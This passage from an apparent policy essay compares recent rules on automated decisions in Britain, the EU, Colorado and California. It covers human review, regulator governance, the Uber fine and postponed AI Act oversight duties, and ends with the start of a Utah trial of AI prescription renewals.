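The government has called the new rules a "more permissive framework", as quoted by the law firm Wiggin. The economic argument is that organisations could make many more decisions quickly and cheaply if they didn't have to fit each one into a narrow exception. The ICO mentions speed and consistency, and adds that an organisation can audit and improve a program's criteria, which is harder to do with the habits of individual employees. Automation can also help a small company handle more customers, which may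 bring more competition and better offers.

In January 2026 the technology and business secretaries asked the regulator to build on its earlier "growth commitments" and produce a plan for safe innovation with AI, according to the ICO (2026).

These benefits are plausible, and the old exceptions did not distinguish well between harmful and harmless automation. But an estimate of the gains has to subtract the harm from wrong decisions that people don't challenge, and no organisation has an obvious reason to count those decisions. The law could make them easier to count by requiring organisations to publish how many automated decisions they make, how many people challenge them and how many challenges succeed, but Articles 22A to 22D don't require this.

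The regulator, the ICO, writes that greater speed and consistency are "not enough on their own" to make automated processing necessary, and that an organisation must have no reasonable, less intrusive way to achieve its purpose. But the ICO's recruitment example suggests that this test may be fairly easy to pass. The employer in the example decides that automation is reasonable largely because reading the many applications would take a lot of time, and the ICO presents this reasoning without objection.

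Moving away from EU law could also disrupt data transfers from the EU. Hogan Lovells' *AI and Automated Decision-Making in the UK (Part I)* calls the new rules on automated decisions, together with looser rules on reusing data to train AI, Britain's "most material divergence" from the EU regulation since Brexit. Personal data can move freely from the EU to Britain only while the European Commission considers British data protection adequate. Losing that status would be expensive for companies that operate in both places, so ministers have a reason not to use their powers under Article 22D to weaken the rules much further.

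### The token human

A lender owes an applicant the four safeguards only if no human was meaningfully involved in the decision. This gives the lender a reason to have an employee approve each refusal in a few seconds and then claim that the decision was not solely automated. The applicant would then be worse off than if the computer had openly refused her, because the lender would deny that Article 22C entitled her to an explanation or a review, even though no one had given her case any real thought.

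This incentive predates the new law, which may have weakened it. Under the old article, a company could avoid a prohibition by adding a token human to the process. Now it would avoid only the duties to explain and review decisions. Since complying with those duties is fairly cheap, many lenders may prefer to automate openly.

Defenders of the law can also point out that token involvement by an employee does not meet the ICO's test of meaningful human involvement, and that the organisation should record what the employee did. A company that wrongly claims human involvement must still provide the safeguards, and the regulator can fine it if it does not.

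In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €825 million for automatically suspending and deactivating drivers because of low ratings or suspected fraud, according to *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026) by the law firm Mills & Reeve. Uber has appealed. The firm warns that the more permissive British rules would not necessarily have made Uber's process legal, because the company would still have had to provide information and a human review.

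That case shows what a determined regulator can do under the EU's stricter article. The British evidence is less encouraging. The ICO examined automated recruitment and concluded that employers need more safeguards "than our evidence suggests are currently in place" (quoted in Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision making mean*).

Token involvement is also hard to detect from outside. An applicant who receives a refusal with an employee's name on it can't tell whether that employee spent 20 minutes on her case or two seconds. The regulator could find out by asking how long reviewers take and how often they disagree with the system. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* gives it more ways to get this information. Mondaq's *What The ICO's Transformation Into The Information Commission Means For Your Organisation* (2026) lists new powers to compel witnesses to attend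 interviews and to require reports from approved experts. The regulator could use such a report to audit a company's automated decisions as a whole.

### A regulator in transition

For at least nine months, organisations could use their new freedom without the regulator's final guidance on what meaningful involvement requires. The ICO (2026) consulted on its draft guidance from 31 March to 29 May 2026, starting almost two months after the rules took effect. It had expected at one point to finish the guidance in the summer, according to Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*, but its *Technology* page later gave the date as winter 2026. On 13 November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still called the guidance "forthcoming".

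Since May 2026 the regulator has had a legal duty to write a code of practice on AI and automated decisions. Courts will have to take the code into account in relevant cases, and so will the regulator when it enforces the law. Mondaq does not expect the code to take effect before 2027.

The same Act also changed how the regulator is run. Until 30 September 2026, a single person, the Information Commissioner, held all its legal powers. These then passed to an Information Commission, whose executive and non-executive members take decisions together, according to *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator*, a statement from the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport. The new body keeps the initials ICO and has the same responsibilities.

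In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK's Data Watchdog Gets a Makeover to Match Growing Demands* (2026), Paul Arnold, the data regulator's chief executive, argued for replacing the single commissioner with a board. He called it "almost preposterous" to give one person responsibility for such a large regulator. He also said a board with staggered terms would avoid a sudden change of policy every five years, when a new commissioner arrived. He acknowledged that a single commissioner had been able to open investigations and take enforcement action quickly.

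A board could make the regulator more independent or less. A government that wanted a more compliant regulator would have to replace several people over several years, and members who disagreed with one another would be harder to pressure than one commissioner. But the government appoints the chair and non-executive members, and can choose people who share its view of growth. The bigger test of the board's independence will come when a minister's request for growth conflicts with an investigation into a large employer or a government department. The new structure allows the board to resist such pressure but does not guarantee that it will.

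The Commission also started without a permanent leader. John Edwards, the last commissioner, was supposed to become its first chair. The ICO (2026) confirmed his resignation on 19 June, after an independent workplace investigation concluded that his conduct had fallen short of the standards expected of a public official. When the Commission took over, the government was still recruiting a chair, and Arnold was only interim chief executive. The board appointed one of its members, Maggie Carver, as deputy chair to do the chair's job in the meantime.

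In November the government launched an independent review, led by the barrister Karon Monaghan, of the Information Commission's culture, accountability and governance. The review will also examine the Commission's relationship with its sponsoring department, according to DCMS's *Independent review of culture at the Information Commission launched*, and should report in early 2027.

If the lender ignores the woman with the wrong credit report or reviews her case carelessly, she can use the data protection complaints process that organisations have had to run since 19 June 2026, and then turn to the regulator. That same month, Computer Weekly's *UK data regulator slammed over lack of action on complaints* (2026) reported that critics were threatening the regulator with legal action for "ignoring" thousands of complaints. They called its new way of sorting them a "digital bin". These are accusations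 by opponents, and a regulator with limited staff has to choose its cases. But Article 22C relies on individuals to notice and pursue mistakes, and a company has much less reason to take their challenges seriously if it expects the regulator to do nothing.

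## The European Union's Digital Omnibus

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed its own changes to Article 22. They were part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of two proposals to amend several digital laws, with the stated aim of simplifying them. The first, which would amend the GDPR and the rules on cookies, data sharing and the reporting of cyber incidents, was still a proposal in November 2026. The second postponed the main duties in the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, and took effect in July 2026.

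The GDPR covers any program, however simple, that uses personal data to make decisions. The AI Act leaves out programs that only carry out rules written entirely by people. A system like Robodebt would therefore fall under the GDPR but probably not under the AI Act.

### Article 22, existing and proposed

The Commission wanted to replace the first two paragraphs of Article 22 and leave the rest unchanged. Its proposed wording appears in the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), a working document for the national governments, which negotiate EU laws in the Council.

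| | Existing Article 22 | Commission's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A person has a right "not to be subject to" a solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects | Such a decision "may be based solely on automated processing", but only in the three cases below |
| Contract | The decision is necessary for a contract with the person | The same, "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means" |
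| Legislation | EU or national law authorises the decision and provides suitable safeguards | The same |
| Consent | The person has explicitly consented | The same |
| Human intervention and the right to contest | Compulsory where the organisation relies on contract or consent | Unchanged |

European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of campaign groups, objects to both changes. EDRi's *Beyond Simplification* describes a shift in the starting point from a prohibition with limited exceptions to a permission with conditions.

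On paper, this shift is smaller than it sounds. The same three cases are allowed, and everything else remains forbidden. The new wording would even make clear that the article protects people who never invoke it, as the data protection authorities already hold.

The change of emphasis could still matter in court. Judges tend to read exceptions to a prohibition narrowly, and may have less reason to do so if the law presents automation as allowed under certain conditions. But that effect is speculative, whereas the clause on contracts would change the outcome of particular cases.

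### When a contract "needs" a computer

Suppose 40 people apply to rent a flat, and the company letting it wants a program to choose the tenant. Today the company would struggle to show that automation was necessary, because an employee could read the applications in an afternoon. Under the proposal, it would no longer matter that an employee could do the job. The company could argue that the decision was necessary for the contract, whether a person or a program made it, because it has to choose a tenant before it can sign a lease.

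On that reading, the condition would exclude very little, because almost every contract begins with a decision about whether to deal with the other party. EDRi expects automated decisions to become the default in employment, credit and access to services.

The Commission wanted legal certainty, and the problem it was trying to solve was real. With enough staff, humans could make any decision, so the contract exception would almost never apply if the mere possibility of a human decision ruled it out. For example, a shop that offers credit at an online checkout could employ people to consider every purchase, but its customers might wait for hours.

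The proposed clause does more than solve that problem. Legislators could instead ask whether a human could make the decision in a reasonable time and at a reasonable cost. The online shop might then be free to automate, while the letting company would not. The explanatory part of the Commission's text does include one limit: an organisation with several equally effective automated methods should use the least intrusive one. But the letting company would only have to compare its program with other automated methods, not with its employee.

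A rejected rental applicant could still ask the company for human intervention and contest the result. But, as under Britain's new law, she would have to notice the problem and object, and the property might already be leased to someone else by then.

The clause would change little for government decisions, which mostly rely on the exception for legislation. It would mainly benefit employers, lenders and online platforms. Britain went much further by no longer requiring most decisions to fit one of the three exceptions.

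### The Council backs away

The Council presidency circulated its compromise text on 20 February 2026. According to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the presidency dropped the changes to Article 22. EDRi also welcomed the removal of a new definition of personal data. That definition would have let a company treat information as non-personal if it could not itself identify the people concerned. Article 22 protects people only when an organisation processes their personal data, so a narrower definition could have weakened the article without changing its wording.

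Two EU data protection bodies had delivered a joint opinion on the proposal ten days before the presidency's text. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the national regulators, and the European Data Protection Supervisor oversees the EU's own institutions. EDRi lists data protection authorities among the critics whose concerns the governments had heard.

A less noticed amendment concerned who decides which uses of data need a risk assessment. Organisations must assess the dangers of high-risk processing before they start it, and each country's regulator now publishes a list of cases that need an assessment. The Commission proposed a single EU list, which the EDPB would draft and the Commission would adopt, changing it if necessary. The Council presidency's version would let the EDPB issue the list itself. Companies would still have one list instead of 27, but independent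 regulators would keep control of its contents.

The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the governments had agreed their negotiating position on 21 October. The Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* lists changes to the GDPR, including a definition of scientific research, lighter duties to inform people in low-risk situations and more time to report data breaches. The law firm Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) gives a similar list and adds that organisations would have to report only breaches likely to cause a high risk. Neither list includes Article 22, which is consistent with EDRi's account of the February text.

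The clause could still return. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that negotiations will begin only after the European Parliament has agreed its own position. The existing Article 22 applies until the two sides settle on a text.

### Five billion euros

The Commission's main argument for the package is that it would lower compliance costs. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) puts the promised saving at €5 billion by 2029, or roughly €11 for each person in the EU. This figure covers the whole package, from cookie banners to AI, so it does not show how much companies would save from a looser Article 22. That amount is needed to weigh the change against the harm from additional wrong decisions.

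Business groups wanted the governments to keep more of the Commission's plan. The Swedish employers' confederation, Svenskt Näringsliv, complained that the Council was retreating from simplification and that the Omnibus had taken a step in "completely the wrong direction" (translated from *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler*). EDRi thinks the revised text is still harmful and wants legislators to reject the Omnibus altogether.

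Part of the disagreement is about what counts as simplification. A standard form for reporting data breaches saves work without changing anyone's rights, and EDRi would accept a few targeted changes if legislators tightened them. But it argues that changes to rights need a full legislative proposal and an assessment of their effect on fundamental rights. It also doubts that small firms, which the Commission says it wants to help, would gain much, because many of the amendments favour companies with large stores of data.

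By that standard, the contract clause was not a simplification. It would allow the letting company to automate a decision that it probably has to leave to a person today, but it would not reduce the number of forms the company has to fill in.

### Human oversight under the AI Act

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. These include systems that screen job applicants, assess people's creditworthiness or help public authorities decide who should receive benefits. Article 14 requires the provider, usually the company that develops the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing it must be able to:

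- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it goes wrong;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt the system safely.

Article 26 separately requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

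Article 14 requires that people have a working way to stop a system, which Baum and Laux call a "switch". It does not generally require anyone to approve each decision, which they call a "gate". The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on a street camera to a database, where two qualified people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

The AI Act fills a gap in Article 22. Suppose a benefits office uses a machine-learning model to flag possibly fraudulent claims, and an official decides whether to stop each payment. If she considers every case properly, the decision is not solely automated and Article 22 probably does not apply. But the model still influences her, and she can't correct for its weaknesses unless she knows what they are. Article 14 would require the developer to give her the means to understand and reject a flag, and Article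 26 would require the office to give her the training and authority to do so.

### Postponed by 16 months

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for systems used in areas such as recruitment, credit and benefits. Legislators adopted the AI part of the Omnibus on 29 June, according to the Society for Computers & Law. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that it entered into force on 27 July, six days before the deadline.

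The new starting date for those systems is 2 December 2027. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices and lifts, the date moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The postponed duties include human oversight, risk management, record-keeping and checks on data quality. The same law added protections, including a ban from December 2026 on AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

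Postponing an oversight duty has the same effect as repealing it for people harmed during the delay. If someone's benefit stops in March 2027 because an official trusted a faulty flag, the official may have had no training, and the developer will have had no duty under Article 14 to make the flag understandable to the official.

Some effects will also outlast the delay. Under the AI Act's transitional rules, a high-risk system already on the market when the duties start is generally exempt from them until its design changes significantly. A recruitment tool that a company sells in November 2027 could therefore remain exempt for years. The rules are stricter for systems intended for public authorities, but the original Act still gave those authorities until August 2030 to make older systems comply.

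The Commission replied that the duties could not work yet because the technical standards meant to show companies how to comply were not ready, and some countries had not appointed the authorities that would enforce the rules. This is a serious argument, because a developer needs some agreed way to tell whether people can oversee its system "effectively", and a large company can afford more legal advice on that question than a small one. A duty that no authority enforces may also do little to protect people.

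The lack of finished standards is a better argument for postponing some duties than for postponing all of them. The benefits office doesn't need a technical standard to choose and train a competent official and let her reject the model's output. In a joint opinion on the AI proposal in January 2026, the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor raised concerns about the delay's effect on fundamental rights and suggested keeping the original timetable for certain obligations. Legislators could also have started the duties on time and delayed the fines until the standards were ready.

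The Commission, the standards bodies and the national governments were responsible for these preparations, but the people the systems assess bear the risk of the delay. The postponement reduces oversight, even though the law sets an end date. If the standards are late again in 2027, the Commission can make the same argument for another extension.

People still have some protection in the meantime. Since February 2025 the AI Act has banned certain practices, including some forms of social scoring. Discrimination law and national rights of appeal still apply. The AI Act also contains a right to an explanation of certain decisions, but only for high-risk systems, so its practical value before December 2027 is doubtful. For decisions made without meaningful human involvement, the strongest protection is still Article 22 of the GDPR.

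### Uber and the existing Article 22

The Dutch fine on Uber shows how much Article 22 can do in its present form. The regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, decided the case on 17 August 2026 and announced its decision four days later. The EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* summarises the findings that Uber broke the prohibition on fully automated decisions between 2018 and 2022 and did not tell drivers enough about those decisions. Uber has since stopped the practices.

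Uber's software checked for signs of fraud, such as unnecessary detours that raised the fare or trips that drivers accepted without meaning to complete, and suspended the accounts of drivers it flagged. It also suspended drivers with low customer ratings and, according to the regulator, removed some of them permanently. The French regulator, which worked on the case with the Dutch one, reports that the finding was based on "the complete absence of human intervention in the decision-making process" (CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026)).

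Suppose a driver takes a longer route because a road is closed, and the software suspends him for fraud on a Friday evening. Even if an employee restores his account on Monday, he has lost a weekend's earnings. Monique Verdier, the Dutch regulator's deputy chair, said a human being should have looked at such decisions "first" (quoted in PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026)). In her view, a right to complain afterwards does not make up for the missing human check.

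Uber disputes part of the account. According to Sterling's Reuters report, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, the company said that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, that it had never automated permanent deactivations, and that drivers could dispute a suspension. It also called the fine disproportionate, saying that only 126 drivers in Europe had lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. That number leaves out other years and other reasons, including suspected fraud. The regulator has not published a total, so it is hard to judge how many people the system harmed.

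The fine is about 1.85 per cent of Uber's 2025 turnover of roughly €44.5 billion, less than half the legal maximum of 4 per cent. The EDPB notes that no court has yet made a final decision on Uber's appeal, and one may well take years. PPC Land cites a May 2026 analysis that found courts had annulled, or companies were challenging, close to 40 per cent of the €7.1 billion in fines announced under the GDPR.

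The analysis of Uber's case "would have looked different" under the Commission's version of Article 22, according to PPC Land. Uber could have argued that it had to police fraud and poor service to perform its contracts with drivers, and the regulator could no longer have replied that employees were able to do this. But Uber would still have had to let drivers obtain human intervention and contest the decision. It would also still have had to inform people about automated decisions, so the second finding would probably have stood. The most likely change is that Uber could lawfully have suspended drivers first and offered them a human review later.

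The case also shows how much enforcement depends on persistent complainants. A French human rights group, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, complained in 2020 on behalf of more than 170 drivers, and the fine came six years later. Most people could not organise anything similar, and many don't know their rights. In a survey that the Dutch regulator published in April 2026, almost 40 per cent of people in the Netherlands were unaware that they could insist on a human stepping in. Regulators also have limited capacity. The Dutch authority imposed fines in only 0.03 per cent of its cases between 2018 and 2023, according to PPC Land, though authorities can order a company to change its practices without fining it. In August 2026, for example, a Berlin court upheld an order against a solar firm that ran automated credit checks on potential customers before visiting their homes.

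The Uber investigation grew out of requests for data. The Swiss group PersonalData.io had helped the French drivers ask Uber what information lay behind decisions about their work, and is now preparing a class action to seek compensation for them, Sterling reports. The GDPR gives everyone this right of access, and the Omnibus would limit it. The Commission proposed letting organisations refuse or charge for requests from people who abuse the right for purposes "other than the protection of their data". Uber might have argued that drivers in a dispute over their livelihoods were doing that. The governments' version is narrower and requires the organisation to demonstrate an "abusive intention". Lewis Silkin gives the example of someone who sends large numbers of near-identical requests solely to cause harm, which does not describe the drivers.

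## Colorado's AI Act, replaced before it took effect

The EU postponed its duties on high-risk AI but kept them. Colorado postponed a similar law, known as the Colorado AI Act, in 2025 and then replaced it on 14 May 2026, less than seven weeks before it would have taken effect. The original would have required companies to check their systems for discrimination before anyone complained. The replacement mostly gives people information and a chance to ask for reconsideration after a decision goes against them.

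American employers, landlords and lenders generally need no permission to automate decisions, so Colorado's lawmakers were arguing only about what checks to require. Neither the original law nor its replacement authorises automated decisions.

### What the 2024 Act would have required

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) defined a system as "high-risk" if it made, or was a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision". This meant a decision with a significant effect on someone's access to education, work, credit, housing, insurance, health care, legal services or essential government services. The Act covered systems that infer from their inputs how to produce an output, which includes machine learning but may exclude a simple formula.

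The Act required developers, who build the systems, and deployers, who use them, to take "reasonable care" to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. It defined such discrimination as unlawful differences in treatment or impact based on characteristics such as race, sex, age or disability. If a company carried out the Act's more specific duties, a court would presume it had taken reasonable care unless the state's attorney general showed otherwise.

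If a supermarket chain had bought a program that scores job applications, the developer would have had to give the chain a summary of the training data, a description of the program's known limitations and an account of how it had tested the program for discrimination. The chain would have needed a risk management programme and an impact assessment covering the program's purpose, data, performance and risks of discrimination. It would have had to repeat the assessment every year, and within 90 days of any substantial change. If it discovered that the program had discriminated, it would have had 90 days to tell the attorney general.

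The chain would also have had to tell applicants about the program before using it on them. It would have had to give rejected applicants the main reasons for the decision, including how far the program contributed and where its data came from. They could have corrected wrong data and appealed, with a human reviewing the appeal "if technically feasible".

The impact assessment was probably the most valuable of these duties, because it was the closest thing in the Act to a systemic audit. The company would have assessed itself, which is a weakness, but the attorney general could have demanded to see the result.

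### The argument over cost

Governor Jared Polis signed the Act on 17 May 2024 with reservations and urged lawmakers to "significantly improve" it before it took effect, according to Workforce Bulletin, a law firm's blog. It was then due to take effect on 1 February 2026. In August 2025 lawmakers postponed that date to 30 June 2026, and several attempts to amend the Act's substance failed. The replacement bill was under deliberation on 1 May 2026, passed the legislature on 12 May and was signed on 14 May, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Colorado General Assembly adopted bill concerning the use of automated decision-making technology*. Senator Robert Rodriguez sponsored both laws.

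Lathrop GPM's *Colorado Enacts New Law Regulating Automated Decision-Making Technology* reports that business critics objected mainly to the risk management programmes and impact assessments. Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* calls the Act's provisions "onerous". The critics had a point, because "reasonable care" is a vague standard and a company operating in many states would have had to write assessments to satisfy a single state.

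The Act addressed part of this complaint by largely exempting deployers with fewer than 50 employees from the risk programme and the assessment, provided they used the system as intended and did not train it on their own data. It also allowed deployers to use one assessment for several comparable systems, or to use a similar assessment written for another law.

The federal Justice Department made a broader argument about competitiveness, claiming that American success in AI depends on "removing barriers to innovation and adoption across sectors", as quoted by Proskauer. This forecast covers the whole economy and includes no estimate of what an assessment in Colorado would cost.

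In *Colorado Passes First-in-the-Nation Artificial Intelligence Consumer Protection Law* (2024), a press release on Representative Manny Rutinel's campaign site, Manny for Colorado, the Act's sponsors replied that it set reasonable standards for transparency and accountability. A more specific reason to put the burden on companies is that a rejected applicant can't see how the program scored everyone else. Discrimination was already illegal, but without those scores she can't tell whether the program marks down older people. The company can find out, but it may prefer not to know unless the law requires it to check.

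### The two laws, duty by duty

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) keeps the idea of a consequential decision but drops most of what companies had to do before making one.

| Duty | 2024 Act | 2026 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | AI systems that infer how to produce an output | Any computation on personal data that "materially influences" the decision |
| Preventing discrimination | Reasonable care | No separate duty; existing discrimination law applies |
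| Risk programme and yearly impact assessment | Required, with an exemption for many small firms | None |
| Developer's documents | Training data, limitations, tests for discrimination | Training data, limitations, instructions for human review |
| Reporting discrimination to the attorney general | Within 90 days of discovery | None |
| Notice before the decision | Directly to the person, if possible | A prominent public notice is enough |
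| Explanation of an adverse decision | Main reasons, the system's contribution, types and sources of data | Within 30 days, the decision and the system's role; data types and sources on request |
| Correcting data | Opportunity to correct | Instructions for correcting facts, but not scores or predictions |
| Human review | On appeal, "if technically feasible" | On request, "to the extent commercially reasonable" |
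| Enforcement | Attorney general only | Attorney general only, normally after 60 days to fix the violation |

Companies gained the most, since they no longer have to examine their systems for bias in advance or report what they find. Hospitals and other health bodies covered by the federal health privacy law are exempt from nearly all of the new duties, except when they act as employers. They only have to give patients a general notice that they use such technology, and some further information when a system decides who gets financial help. A patient whose hospital uses a program to rank people for treatment would therefore have no right to human review under the Act.

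Consumers did gain from the broader definition of the technology, which covers fixed points formulas as well as learned models, and from a deadline for companies to explain their decisions. Holland & Knight (2026) also notes that the law voids terms in contracts between developers and deployers that would make one company pay for the other's own discriminatory acts, so a developer can't pass the whole risk to its customers.

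The new law covers work only where there is, or may be, an employer-employee relationship, and it excludes activities relating to fraud prevention technology. In Europe, an Uber program suspended drivers' accounts for suspected fraud. A self-employed driver in Colorado suspended in the same way would probably have no right to have the decision reviewed.

### One rejected application

Suppose the supermarket chain receives 2,000 applications for 20 jobs, and its program rejects 1,800 people before anyone reads their CVs. One of those rejected managed a shop for six years, but the program read the dates as six months. Within 30 days the chain sends her a notice describing the decision and the program's role in it. The 2024 Act would have required the chain to give the main reasons too, but its replacement doesn't, so she may not realise the program misread her dates.

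She asks for human review anyway. The 2026 Act defines "meaningful human review" well. The reviewer must have authority to override the decision, be trained for the task, consider the available relevant primary evidence, and not default to the program's output. A trained reviewer who read her CV would see the mistake immediately.

But the chain owes her this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", and the Act doesn't define that phrase. Suppose a review takes 20 minutes and staff time costs US$40 an hour. If 180 of the rejected applicants ask for a review, the work takes 60 hours and costs US$2,400, which a supermarket chain would struggle to call unreasonable. If all 1,800 ask, it costs US$24,000, or US$1,200 for each job the chain is filling, and the chain has a stronger case for refusing. A company can therefore justify refusing human review more easily when it rejects more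 people by machine.

The chain could not have used that argument under the 2024 Act, because a person can read a CV, so human review was technically feasible whatever it cost. But the 2024 Act did not define human review, and a clerk's quick look at the score might have satisfied it. The replacement law entitles fewer people to human review, but the review it requires is better.

If the chain refuses, the applicant can't sue under the Act. She can complain to the attorney general, who must normally give the chain 60 days to fix the violation. That requirement lapses in 2030 and doesn't protect companies that break the law knowingly or repeatedly. The chain will have filled its 20 jobs long before a complaint is resolved, and the Act doesn't require it to hold one open. For the 2026–27 budget year, the legislature gave the attorney general's department US$46,190 for the new law, assuming the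 work would take 0.4 of a full-time post.

The attorney general can fix some of this in the rules on human review that the Act requires him to issue by 1 January 2027. For example, he could prohibit refusing a review solely because of the ordinary cost of reading an application.

### Pressure from Washington

In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI from a budget bill. President Trump pursued a similar aim in December with Executive Order 14365. The order set out ways to discourage state AI laws and challenge them in court, including an AI Litigation Task Force in the Justice Department, because a president can't repeal state laws by order. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, has since argued in a proposed policy statement that some state rules affecting the accuracy of AI outputs may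 conflict with federal law. The statement was still a proposal in mid-October 2026.

Colorado was the first target. On 9 April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued the state's attorney general, Phil Weiser. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026) lists four constitutional grounds for the suit: free speech, due process, equal protection and limits on a state's power to burden interstate trade. xAI claimed the Act would force developers to change their models' outputs to fit the state's preferred views. The Justice Department moved to join the case on 24 April.

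The Justice Department objected that the Act required companies to prevent unintentional differences in outcome between groups while exempting some discrimination meant to advance "diversity". The Act's definition of discrimination did exclude systems that a company used solely to widen a pool of applicants or customers "to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". The objection about unintentional differences is weaker, because the definition covered only "unlawful" treatment or impact. On that reading, the Act required companies to look for discrimination but did not widen what counts as discrimination.

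No court has ruled on these arguments. On 27 April, Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung approved a joint request from xAI, the Justice Department and Weiser to suspend enforcement. According to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, Weiser was already sceptical of the Act, and his promise not to enforce it protects only xAI. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) instead describes a general bar on penalties and investigations.

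The order also covers the replacement law, according to The Legal 500's *Automated Decisions* (10 November 2026). The attorney general may not investigate or punish violations of either law that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction. xAI can make that request until 28 days after Colorado adopts its final rules. The state had scheduled a public hearing on the rules for 26 October, and the article describes the rulemaking as still under way.

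If Colorado adopts the rules on 1 January 2027 and xAI takes all the time it has to file its request, it will file on 29 January. Even if the court ruled that day, the bar on enforcement would cover violations until 12 February, and judges usually take much longer to rule. The companies' duties still begin on 1 January, but only the attorney general can enforce them. If the supermarket chain wrongly refuses an applicant a review in January, nobody can ever enforce her right to one.

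The replacement law has removed the duty of reasonable care and the diversity exemption, the main targets of the federal complaint. xAI may still argue that the required notices and documents violate its freedom of speech, but the new law looks harder to challenge.

### California's human check

California has added a duty to check some automated decisions before they take effect. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", on 30 September 2026. From 1 July 2027 it will restrict the use of software to discipline or dismiss employees, including state and local government employees. The final text (GovBuddy, *SB 947*, 2026) covers systems derived from machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI that produce a score, classification or recommendation.

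An employer may not rely "solely" on such a system to discipline or dismiss someone. If it relies "primarily" on the system's output, it must take these steps:

1. It directs a human to corroborate the decision, using either the data behind the output or other relevant information, such as a manager's evaluations, the personnel file, the employee's work, peer reviews or interviews with witnesses.
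2. It discards the output if the human can't corroborate it or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading.
3. It tells the employee in writing, along with the decision, that it relied primarily on a system and that a human corroborated the output. The notice names a contact and explains her right to a description of the data about her.

Suppose a warehouse system recommends dismissing a woman because her scanner was idle for 45 minutes on three shifts, when in fact the scanner was broken and she was waiting for a new one. If her manager asks a colleague what happened, the manager will find there are no grounds to dismiss her. But the law also lets the manager corroborate the recommendation by checking the scanner's own log, which shows the same idle time and adds no new information. *No Robo Bosses Act*, a blog essay by SmarterArticles (2026), compares this to checking a machine's homework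 with the machine's own numbers.

An earlier version of the bill would have prevented this. It required the reviewer to conduct an "independent investigation", according to a California Legislature analysis. Colorado's definition of meaningful review is also stricter, since the reviewer must consider primary evidence and not default to the system's output. California's advantage is that the review must happen before the dismissal, whether or not the employee complains and whatever it costs, which makes the reviewer a gate in Baum and Laux's terms. Colorado's review happens after the decision and only on request.

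Employers may try to avoid the check by claiming that they only consulted the software. Fisher Phillips' *California Set to Restrict AI Use in the Workplace* found the line between "solely" and "primarily" unclear in an earlier bill, and SB 947 uses the same words. But once the Labor Commissioner or a public prosecutor shows that an employer used a system, the employer must prove that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules.

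The California Federation of Labor Unions sponsored the bill. Its president, Lorena Gonzalez, summed up the aim as "That bosses should have souls". Annette Bernhardt of the UC Berkeley Labor Center described workers' fear of losing their jobs and the dehumanising experience of working under an algorithm's control. Danielle Ochs, a lawyer on the employers' side, complained of "10 hoops" for each tool. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026) acknowledged that such systems far exceed human speed and scale, but warned that they can be hazardous without proper oversight.

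The unions gave up a good deal to get the law. Newsom had vetoed a previous bill in October 2025 because of its "unfocused notification requirements", and SB 947 no longer requires employers to tell workers about a system before using it on them. The successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that lawmakers also removed workers' right to sue and replaced a copy of the last 12 months of a worker's data with a description. They changed "worker" to "employee" and dropped "deactivation", the term for shutting a gig worker out of an app, from the main duties. The penalty is US$500 per violation, which might be negligible for a large employer.

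SB 947 adds to California's existing rules. The state's civil rights regulations have applied to automated employment decisions since October 2025 (CDF Labor Law, 2026). Its privacy regulations cover significant decisions about jobs, housing, education, finance and health care when technology replaces or substantially replaces human judgement. Companies that already use such technology must comply by 1 January 2027, the day Colorado's new law takes effect. Human review counts under the privacy regulations only if the reviewer understands the output, considers other relevant information and has authority to change the decision. California also requires companies to assess the risks of their data processing, which can include these automated decisions, so some companies must carry out assessments there that Colorado chose not to require.

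## Utah's permission for an AI system to renew prescriptions

In January 2026 Utah announced a trial in which patients ask an AI system, instead of a doctor's office, to renew their prescriptions. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy signed a 12-month agreement with Doctronic, a New York health technology company, and the state promised not to enforce certain rules against the company during that time. Utah did not change its medical laws for the trial. Doctors check every renewal at first, then fewer at each stage, until they check only a sample.

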